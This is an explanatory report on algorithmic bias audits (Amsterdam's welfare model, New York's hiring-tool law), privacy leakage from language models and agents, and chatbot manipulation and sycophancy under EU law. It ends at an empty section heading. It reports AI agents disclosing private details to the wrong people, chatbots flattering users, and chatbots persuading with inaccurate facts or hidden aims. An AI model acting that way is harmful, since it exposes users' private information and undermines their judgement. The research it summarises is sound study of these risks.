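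Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western ones carry the label. Weighting each labelled non-Western case by 50/60 and each labelled Western case by 50/40 brings both totals to 50. The unlabelled cases also total 50 in each group if the non-Western ones are weighted by 50/40 and the Western ones by 50/60. Both groups then have the same base rate, so the model is less likely to treat features linked to nationality as signs of a problem.

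In tests, reweighting almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants in the false positive share. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. These results show a trade-off between fairness definitions, but Lighthouse goes too far in describing such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed. The theorems rule out equality on every measure, but not improvement on several.

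From June to August 2023, the city ran a live pilot in which the model processed nearly 1,600 applications and a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The project's manager wanted to test for about another year, but the city official responsible for social affairs stopped the pilot in late November 2023.

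Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could easily have raised, but finds the direction of the bias harder to explain. Chance may have contributed. If half of 1,600 applications came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of men and 18.3 per cent of women (a rate 22 per cent higher), the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap would run from just below zero to about 7 percentage points.

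The journalists' data have other limits. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests and returned only totals. Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers but could not check them against the records. The city also failed to reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its figures for the reweighted model did not exactly match those in its bias report, although the conclusions were substantively the same.

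The totals covered one characteristic at a time, such as gender or citizenship, which can hide bias against people with a particular combination of characteristics. Suppose a model wrongly flags 5 per cent of Dutch men and of migrant women, but 15 per cent of Dutch women and of migrant men. If the four groups are equal in size, the rate is 10 per cent for men, women, Dutch people and migrants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that reweighting might leave this kind of bias in place.

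### What a bias-audit law measures

New York City prescribes a measure of fairness for hiring tools, whereas Amsterdam chose its own. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) allows employers to use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and they have published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected group. In the city's example, a tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants (52 per cent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44 per cent), which gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84.

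US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) points out that Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

The impact ratio is a form of statistical parity, so it doesn't measure whether the applicants selected were the ones who deserved it. A tool that picked the best half of White applicants and a random half of Black applicants would get a perfect ratio of 1.00 while rejecting many of the best Black applicants.

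For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers may use a much higher cutoff. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the 20 highest scores belong to 16 men and 4 women. The auditor reports a ratio of 1.00 between the women's rate and the men's. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, the ratio of interview rates is 0.25.

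Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. In the city's example, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8, at 0.789. The tool selected 7 of these 17 women, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to about 0.90. A sample this small is weak evidence, but under the 2 per cent rule the auditor may omit the group altogether.

Missing information about applicants is a larger problem. The same example leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or ethnicity. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected them, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170/640 and the impact ratio 0.51. If it had selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to 116 published audits, of which 83 per cent lacked sex or ethnicity data for some applicants. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could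 have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this case is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing people had the same demographic mix as the others, the share below 0.8 was 28 per cent.

Even a complete audit may include few or none of an employer's own applicants, because the rules let auditors pool data from several employers. When there are too few real applicants, auditors may use test data instead, and Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that relied on randomly generated scores.

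A different kind of test changes only the applicant's name and checks whether the decision changes. *AgentFairBench* (2026) treats such tests as a complement to impact ratios because they provide evidence about how the tool decides. However, they would miss the bank's postcode bias because changing the name does not change the postcode. Both methods also work only where someone thinks to apply them. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that prominent audits focus on consequential settings such as hiring, although stereotyping in everyday interactions can also do harm.

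Weak enforcement has added to these gaps. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that violations are rare.

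The department's commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, had told the city council that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm conducts bias audits, reports that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The department declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

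Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a data analysis division. Stricter enforcement would produce more and better audits, but those audits would still have no pass mark and would not show whether a tool rejects qualified people.

Other laws regulate effects or require only disclosure. Illinois prohibits the use of AI in employment decisions if it has the effect of discriminating. Connecticut's rules, which take effect in October 2027, require employers to tell applicants about a tool but don't require a bias audit, though courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing. Burrows argues that traditional US civil rights law has a more useful test, which is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. She warns that the Trump administration is attacking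 the part of that law that covers unintentional discrimination.

### Whether the old process was any fairer

Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When the city stopped Smart Check, it returned to a process that its own analysis had found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, told the journalists that returning to this process was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct.

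If a model wrongly flags fewer people in every group than caseworkers do, rejecting it because some bias remains causes more needless investigations. This is a serious objection to judging a model only against perfect fairness, but it does not settle whether the remaining bias is acceptable.

The comparison has to include the number of people harmed as well as the gap between groups. Suppose caseworkers wrongly flag 30 of every 1,000 men and 45 of every 1,000 women, while a model wrongly flags 50 and 61. The ratio of women's to men's error rates is lower with the model (1.22 instead of 1.5), but the model harms more people in both groups.

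The pilot provides only part of this comparison. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had nothing to compare it with, whereas the Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside it. Both report that investigations increased and that the model was no real improvement at choosing whom to investigate. The pilot therefore did not show that Smart Check would do less harm than even a biased human process.

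Smart Check also had alternatives besides the caseworkers' process. The city estimated that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, recalled discussing whether that money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply for it. Amsterdam had also promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

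## Why privacy loss survives data protection measures

Before Amsterdam tested Smart Check, it consulted its data protection officer and assessed the system's effects on privacy. Such a review covers why an organisation collects personal data, how much it keeps and who may see it. If a high risk remains, the GDPR requires the organisation to consult the regulator. But a model trained on lawfully collected data can still repeat personal details or reveal facts that nobody collected, and an AI agent with permission to read a file can pass the file's contents to the wrong person.

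### Details a model memorises

A language model learns by predicting the next word in its training text, and sometimes it learns a passage so closely that it can repeat it. Researchers call this memorisation. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training sequences. They are more likely to memorise passages that occur many times in the data.

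Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, measured how often language models reproduce contact details from their training text. In a public collection of training text, they confirmed by hand 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet). They then prompted models trained on that collection with the words that came before each detail in the original document. The largest model, Pythia-6.9B, reproduced 13.6 per cent of the details exactly, including almost a fifth of the email addresses. The smallest reproduced 2.7 per cent.

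A model that sees a person's name and employer may guess their email address from the usual pattern, so an exact match doesn't prove memorisation. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 32 languages with a different family of models. The largest model completed only 1.08 per cent of email addresses and 0.23 per cent of phone numbers. When it got an email address right, the prompt had already revealed about 90 per cent of it on average. Without such strong clues, success fell almost to zero. Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overestimated the risk. The 13.6 per cent figure probably includes some guesses too.

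The models also guessed addresses of people who were not in the training data. Subramani and colleagues recommend filtering personal details out of training text, which helps prevent memorisation but cannot stop a model from guessing those details correctly.

Tests can also understate how much a model has memorised. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* points out that a model may have memorised a passage even if a test fails to extract it, since a different prompt might succeed.

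### Whether someone was in the data

The mere fact that a person's record was in the training data can be sensitive. If a clinic trains a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who can show that a man's record was included has learned his diagnosis. Tests for whether a record was included, called membership inference, rely on models usually making slightly more confident predictions on text they were trained on.

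Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models to find out how well a strong test can detect whether a record was in a model's training data. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random training record above a random outside one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Under realistic training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7. Repeating the training data made the test more accurate. For one small model, the AUC was 0.62 after training once on its data and 0.74 after training twice on half as much data.

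Models can reveal more about their training data when a firm trains them further on its own smaller dataset. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.74 for a test of whether records were used to train such a version of Llama 3.1 8B. The test identified 12.4 per cent of training records while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 people, 100 of whom were in the data, it would correctly identify about 12 and wrongly flag nine, which is weak evidence about most people but a serious disclosure for those 12.

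### A safeguard that states its own remainder

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a result, and uses a number, ε (epsilon), to measure what an observer could still learn. In a survey about a medical condition, for example, each person secretly tosses a coin. They answer truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People with the condition say "yes" 75 per cent of the time, and people without it 25 per cent of the time. A "yes" triples the odds that someone has the condition, but doesn't prove it.

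In general, let M be a randomised procedure, such as training a model, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]

An observer who sees the result multiplies their odds that the record was in the data by the ratio of these two probabilities. The ratio cannot exceed e^ε, so the odds can grow by at most that factor. For the survey, where the two datasets differ in one person's true answer, ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

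| ε | Most the odds can grow | Greatest certainty, starting from even odds | Starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% | 0.73% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 75% |

These worst-case bounds hold even for the most exposed record and an observer who already knows every other record. Most observers know far less, so a model with ε = 8 may leak very little in practice, but the guarantee no longer rules out an observer becoming nearly certain that a record was in the training data. The limit is tighter at ε = 2, where a membership test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of records outside the training data can identify at most 7.4 per cent of those in it, compared with 12.4 per cent in the Llama test.

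The protection reduces accuracy. If 10 per cent of people have the condition, the coin-toss survey needs about nine times as many respondents as a direct one to estimate that share with the same precision. Engineers training a model limit each example's influence and add random noise, which also obscures some of what the model should learn.

Google's VaultGemma Team (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter language model in this way, with ε of at most 2 and an allowance of about one in nine billion for outcomes that break the cap. The team tested about a million samples of training text and found no memorisation, while every earlier Gemma model in the comparison showed some. By the 3/n rule, that result alone cannot rule out a memorisation rate of up to three samples per million. VaultGemma answered 11 per cent of questions correctly in a trivia test, compared with 40 per cent for a similar-sized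 Gemma model without the protection. The team judges it to be about as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

Lower accuracy can cause harm. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained an older model on Wikipedia articles about recent AI products and checked the statements it wrote about those products. Without differential privacy, 37.7 per cent were correct. With it, the share fell to 33.8 per cent at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at ε = 8, about the same as before the model had seen the articles (32.9 per cent). A hospital that used differential privacy to protect the patients in its training data might get more false statements about the patients it is treating.

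The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). The training mix could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. For a sequence that appears seven times, the cap on the odds therefore rises from e² to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. A person whose address appears on many web pages has similarly weak protection.

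### Facts that nobody collected

Differential privacy limits what an observer can learn from a person's own data, but the observer can still learn about that person from other people's data. Suppose a supermarket has 10,000 loyalty-card customers, 500 of whom have diabetes. Data from volunteers who shared their diagnosis reveal a shopping pattern that occurs in 60 per cent of people with diabetes and 3 per cent of people without it. The pattern therefore appears in 300 customers with diabetes and 285 without. The supermarket can now raise its estimate of each of these 585 people's chance of having diabetes from 5 to 51 per cent, even if none of them told it anything about their health.

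A customer who refused to join the volunteers is just as exposed as one who agreed. Differential privacy for the volunteers would barely help, because the pattern hardly depends on any one of them. Deleting obviously medical purchases would barely help either, because the remaining groceries may still act as a proxy for diabetes. The 285 customers without diabetes can also be harmed, for example if an insurer buys the list.

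*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) argues that classical data governance covers information an organisation collects, but not information its systems infer, generate or retain. To limit harm from inference, an organisation would have to restrict the conclusions it draws and how it uses them, as well as the data it holds.

### Disclosure through connected tools

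AI agents can also leak personal information that was never in their training data. An assistant that can read a user's email, calendar and documents may put private details from them in a message to someone who should not see them. Access controls don't prevent this, because the agent needs the access to do its job. Researchers assess these leaks by contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow only in ways that suit the setting in which someone shared it. For example, a patient's dentist may need to know about their medication, but their manager does not.

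In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents 117 everyday requests in a simulated workspace. On average, the agents disclosed something inappropriate in 67.9 per cent of scenarios. In a follow-up test, a user asked an agent to send Nora a status update listing the remaining tasks. The agent sent her the entire to-do list, including items about a vet and a plumber.

Models that were good at the task could still leak private information. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the required information in 96.6 per cent of scenarios but leaked private information in 98.3 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.7 supplied the required information in 81.2 per cent and leaked in 13.7 per cent.

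Newer agents still leak private information. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks across 11 applications, such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code framework to 94.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On average, the agents leaked 17.1 per cent of protected credit-card details but 84.7 per cent of personal preferences, so they seem to protect information best when it looks obviously sensitive.

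When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times, Claude Opus 5 leaked at least once in 46 per cent of tasks. If each run had carried an independent 32.5 per cent risk of a leak, about 86 per cent of tasks would have had at least one. The leaks were concentrated in the same tasks, so a firm that only repeats a test may keep finding the same weakness and miss others.

Simple instructions reduce leaks considerably but do not eliminate them. When Goel and Gurevych told three agents to identify the recipient and what would be appropriate for that recipient before writing, leaks fell from 51.7 to 16.2 per cent of the tasks the agents attempted, and the agents supplied the required information more often. A separate filter that removed sensitive items from drafts also reduced leaks, but it deleted so much that the share of messages with the required information fell from 63 to 23 per cent.

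### How much of this happens in ordinary use

Developers can fairly reply that these tests are designed to find leaks. Both agent studies selected scenarios that had already made other agents leak, and Goel and Gurevych say their rates are not estimates of leakage in deployment. Most users never give a model the exact words that preceded a stranger's phone number in its training data. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) notes that what researchers can extract with targeted prompts does not predict what a model produces in normal use. Google says in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) that it saw no personal information in the outputs it classified as memorised.

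The reply is a good reason not to read 32.5 per cent as the share of office requests that end in a leak. If tasks as difficult as those in Guo and colleagues' test made up 1 per cent of requests, and the agent never leaked on the rest, the overall rate would be 0.325 per cent, which is still 3,250 leaks per million requests. Nobody has published the real share of difficult tasks, so the true rate could be much lower or higher.

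Some of these harms also can't be judged by ordinary use, because a stalker or a suspicious employer searches for one particular person and may try many prompts. The victim may never learn of the disclosure, in which case they can't report it or claim compensation.

### Why deletion is hard

The GDPR gives people the right to have an organisation erase their data in certain circumstances. Deleting a database record is easy, but *Memory Undone* (2026) points out that this does not remove the record's influence on models already trained on it. Training on one record slightly changes many parameters that other records also shape, so the model usually has no separate entry for that record to delete.

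The surest way to remove a record's influence from a model is to retrain the model without that record, which is very expensive for a large model. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes how to replay a training run exactly while giving the deleted records no weight. This works only if the developer saved the necessary details during the original run, so it can't help with most existing models.

"Unlearning" methods that require less computation adjust the finished model. One common approach reverses the usual training step to make the model worse at predicting the text it should forget, and trains it further on other text to preserve its abilities. The model may then stop giving an answer but still contain the information behind it.

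Compressing a model can bring back answers that unlearning had suppressed. Firms often compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven unlearning methods on questions about fictitious authors. Four reduced the model's accuracy on these questions to below 4 per cent, but after simulated 4-bit compression it rose to between 5 and 26 per cent. Khan and Sohel's own method kept it at about 4 per cent after compression, but accuracy on questions the model should still have answered fell from over 50 per cent to about 5 per cent.

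These results need some caution because the effect appeared in only one technical set-up. Under 8-bit compression, accuracy was zero even for methods that had failed to make the model forget, so the simulation may have damaged the model. But *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites a separate 2025 study in which 4-bit compression restored up to 83 per cent of the forgotten material. A newer method, *KUDA* (2026), largely withstood compression, though the model lost some general ability at 4 bits.

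Even successful unlearning changes only the model. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same information may survive in search indexes, caches and an agent's long-term memory, and can re-enter the system from there. A firm that tests only the model therefore can't assure a person that their data are gone.

How much removal the law requires is also unsettled. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) argues that anonymising personal data is enough, without removing their influence on the model. The European Commission has proposed a GDPR amendment on sensitive data, such as health records, that developers find in an AI system or its training data. Developers would have to remove such data, but a separate rule would apply where removal takes "disproportionate effort", according to the draft text reproduced by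 CED (2026), a European dentists' association. The Commission's main example, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, is memorised data whose removal would require re-engineering the model. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026. The wording may still change, because the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

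## Why manipulation survives disclosure and bans

A firm that knows or infers that someone is lonely, ill or short of money can use that to influence what they do. The EU's AI Act guards against this mainly by banning the most harmful manipulation and requiring providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with AI. A chatbot can comply with both rules and still change people's opinions or habits to their disadvantage.

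### Persuasion, manipulation and dependence

A bank's chatbot can persuade a customer to open a savings account by giving them the interest rate and fees to weigh up. If it falsely tells an anxious customer that the offer ends in ten minutes, it is manipulating them, because it exploits their anxiety to get around their judgement. Dependence develops more slowly. A companion chatbot, designed to act as a friend or partner, may comfort its user and agree with them every evening until they stop calling their friends, even if no single message was false or pushy.

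It can be hard to classify a single conversation as persuasion or manipulation. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a chatbot instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. People could weigh the facts it gave them, but they did not know it had selected those facts to support one side.

The facts an AI system uses to persuade people may also be wrong. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The most effective of eight persuasion strategies was to give plenty of facts and evidence, but it also made some models less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with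 78 per cent under other instructions.

Checking a chatbot's facts would not show whether it influenced people fairly. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. A chatbot limited to true statements might therefore be just as persuasive, and it could still leave out everything that counts against its position.

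It is also hard to know what a person would have decided without the chatbot. An experiment that compares groups can estimate this only on average. To detect dependence, a provider would need to follow the same user for months and know something about their life outside the app, which would create a privacy problem.

### What the ban covers

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain when the Act's ban on manipulation applies. All of these conditions must hold:

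- Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
- The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

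There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for companies, 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly.

An AI system can manipulate people without anyone intending it to, because it can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback that rewards them. The European Commission makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. Those measures may not prevent every case of harm, so a system can still harm a user when its provider has complied.

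A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but not loneliness or grief. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the first ban can still protect people with other vulnerabilities. But it applies only if someone shows that the system used a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, and it is unclear whether constant agreement counts as one.

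*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by the European consumer organisation BEUC and a law clinic at Sciences Po, argues that the ban rarely applies to companion chatbots, partly because the requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological harm. This seems to overstate the legal limit, since the Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Commission's guidelines explicitly include psychological harm. The argument is more convincing as a point about evidence, because an isolated user may have been lonely before downloading the app, which makes it hard to prove how much the chatbot contributed.

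### What providers must disclose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people learn they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), one prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as companion apps, financial or health advice, and conversations with children or people in distress.

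The notice must make clear that the chatbot is not human, but it does not have to reveal the chatbot's purpose. AI agents must also disclose whom they act for, so someone who receives a message from a campaign's agent should learn who is behind it, but not necessarily what instructions the agent has. The guidelines add that complying with Article 50 does not make a use lawful, because the bans and other rules still apply.

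In each of these invented cases, the provider could meet Article 50 with a clear notice and, where necessary, reminders:

| Conduct | Why the ban might not apply |
|---|---|
| A campaign's chatbot hides its instruction to change people's views on a tax | A changed opinion may not lead to significant harm |
| A companion app flatters a bereaved adult, who gradually withdraws from friends | Grief is not a listed vulnerability, and the cause of the withdrawal is hard to prove |
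| A shop's chatbot invents deadlines, and a million customers each spend €10 more than they would have | The total is €10 million, but no single customer suffers significant harm |

Other laws close part of this gap. The invented deadlines would probably break the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Under that law, the Future of Privacy Forum explains, a practice need only be likely to influence an average consumer's decision. The directive covers only commercial practices, so it would not help voters. The EU's political advertising regulation requires advertisements to name their sponsors, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that it does not govern AI chatbots.

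### Whether a label changes the effect

Earlier research on labels had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI rather than from a human. But how persuasive people find an argument doesn't reliably predict whether it changes their minds, so later studies measured attitudes before and after people saw the arguments.

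*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some saw a label saying an expert AI model had written it, some saw a label saying a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages increased support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The increase differed by 0.11 points between the AI-label and no-label groups (95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so any average effect of the label was probably less than 2 points in either direction.

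Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested labels in live conversations, in the week before Article 50 took effect. They recruited 1,500 British adults, who each had a short chat with the same chatbot about one of 60 policies. The only difference was what people learned about the chatbot:

| What people were told | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
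| That it was AI | 13.1 points |
| That it was AI, plus its persuasive aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

Almost 98 per cent of the people who saw the AI label remembered it. It may have failed because it told them nothing new, since 98 or 99 per cent of people in each of the three groups, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to a chatbot. This can't be the whole explanation, because a label also made no difference in the study by Gallegos and colleagues, where only 31 per cent of the people who read an unlabelled message thought that AI had written it. Many people may judge an argument by its content, whoever wrote it.

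Revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions worked much better. People silently argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. But half of the effect remained, even though they had read that the chatbot would try to change their views and hide its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test which part of the disclosure mattered, and they warn that it may work less well as people get used to it. It also depends on honest reporting by the firm that runs the chatbot, so they recommend making such disclosures, which Article 50 does not currently require, binding and open to audit.

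### Warnings about flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. People tend to prefer a chatbot that takes their side, so a provider that trains its model on users' ratings could make it more sycophantic without meaning to.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and justified. Above the chat, participants saw no message, a notice that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, or the same warning plus a statement that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

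Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The warnings about flattery slightly reduced people's trust in it (by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the measure) and made them less inclined to use it again. But the warnings did not significantly change how far people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

The results do not rule out a small benefit. With the plain flattery warning, people's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 standard deviations, and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.03. All participants talked to the same flattering chatbot, so the experiment could not measure the harm done by flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues instead rely on earlier studies, in which sycophantic chatbots made people less willing to repair a conflict than other chatbots did.

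A provider that measured only trust might conclude that its warning had worked. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing the model's behaviour instead, for example by having it ask questions or present other people's perspectives before siding with the user. This could reduce the hazard itself, but may make the product less popular.

### Beyond the survey

The political experiments show that chatbots can change opinions, sometimes for weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and that 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained a month later. They estimated that a chatbot optimised for persuasion in every way they tested would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. They also estimated that almost 30 per cent of this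 chatbot's factual claims would be inaccurate.

Personalization and model size mattered less than commonly feared. Tailoring arguments to personal information added less than one point to their persuasive effect. The researchers also made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by scoring possible replies and choosing the most persuasive one each time. Safeguards at a few large companies therefore can't prevent others from using AI to persuade people.

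These studies measured what people said about policies, not how they voted or spent money. An average shift of 12 points could mean everyone moved by 12 points, or a quarter of people moved by 48 and the rest did not move. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose issues on which earlier participants had been fairly easy to persuade.

The participants were paid volunteers who had to complete at least two rounds of conversation. Outside a survey, most people may ignore a campaign's chatbot or close it after one message, and Hackenburg and colleagues see this difficulty in keeping people engaged as perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion. The conversations also averaged only nine minutes, whereas someone may talk to a companion app every day for a year. The experiments may therefore overstate the effect of a political chatbot and provide little evidence about long-term dependence.

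### Distress among chatbot users

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis or strong emotional attachment. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. The table converts OpenAI's percentages into numbers of people.

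| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The estimates are also over a year old, and OpenAI warned at the time that they could change materially as its methods and users changed.

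Rare signs are hard to count. Suppose 800,000 of the 800 million users are planning suicide, and a detector finds 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 0.07 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 640,000 people correctly and about 560,000 wrongly. Almost half of the 1.2 million people flagged would not be at risk, and the detector would have missed 160,000 who were.

Even a perfect count would measure distress, not harm caused by the product. Some people turn to a chatbot because they are already suicidal, and the figure of 1.2 million would be the same whether ChatGPT had helped these users or made them worse. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know what happened to them afterwards and how similar people fared without a chatbot. The figure for emotional attachment better reflects the product's effect, since people have to use ChatGPT to become attached to it. But a lonely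 person may have become attached because they had nobody else to talk to.

OpenAI can directly measure how its models respond. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable responses in real conversations by 65 per cent for suicide and self-harm, and by about 80 per cent for emotional reliance. On deliberately difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model behaved as intended 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent. The remaining 9 per cent is not the failure rate in ordinary use. But if even 1 per cent of the 1.2 million people received one harmful response, that would be 12,000 people a week.

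It is also not always clear what a good response is. Clinicians who rated the models' responses agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Long conversations are another difficulty, and users who have grown dependent on a chatbot are probably among those who talk to it longest. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that the company's systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations, and listed long conversations among the areas where it was strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI later reported over 95 per cent reliability on a set of difficult long conversations.

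Companion apps are more openly designed to create attachment. BEUC and its partners tested three products while posing as vulnerable users. They found that Replika had strong protections against harmful content but an immersive design that encouraged dependence. Character AI allowed deception and sexualised content, and Snapchat's My AI restricted some features for young people but still raised concerns. Replika's result shows that a filter can block dangerous messages effectively without preventing dependence, which can develop through harmless messages.

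### What the lawsuits allege

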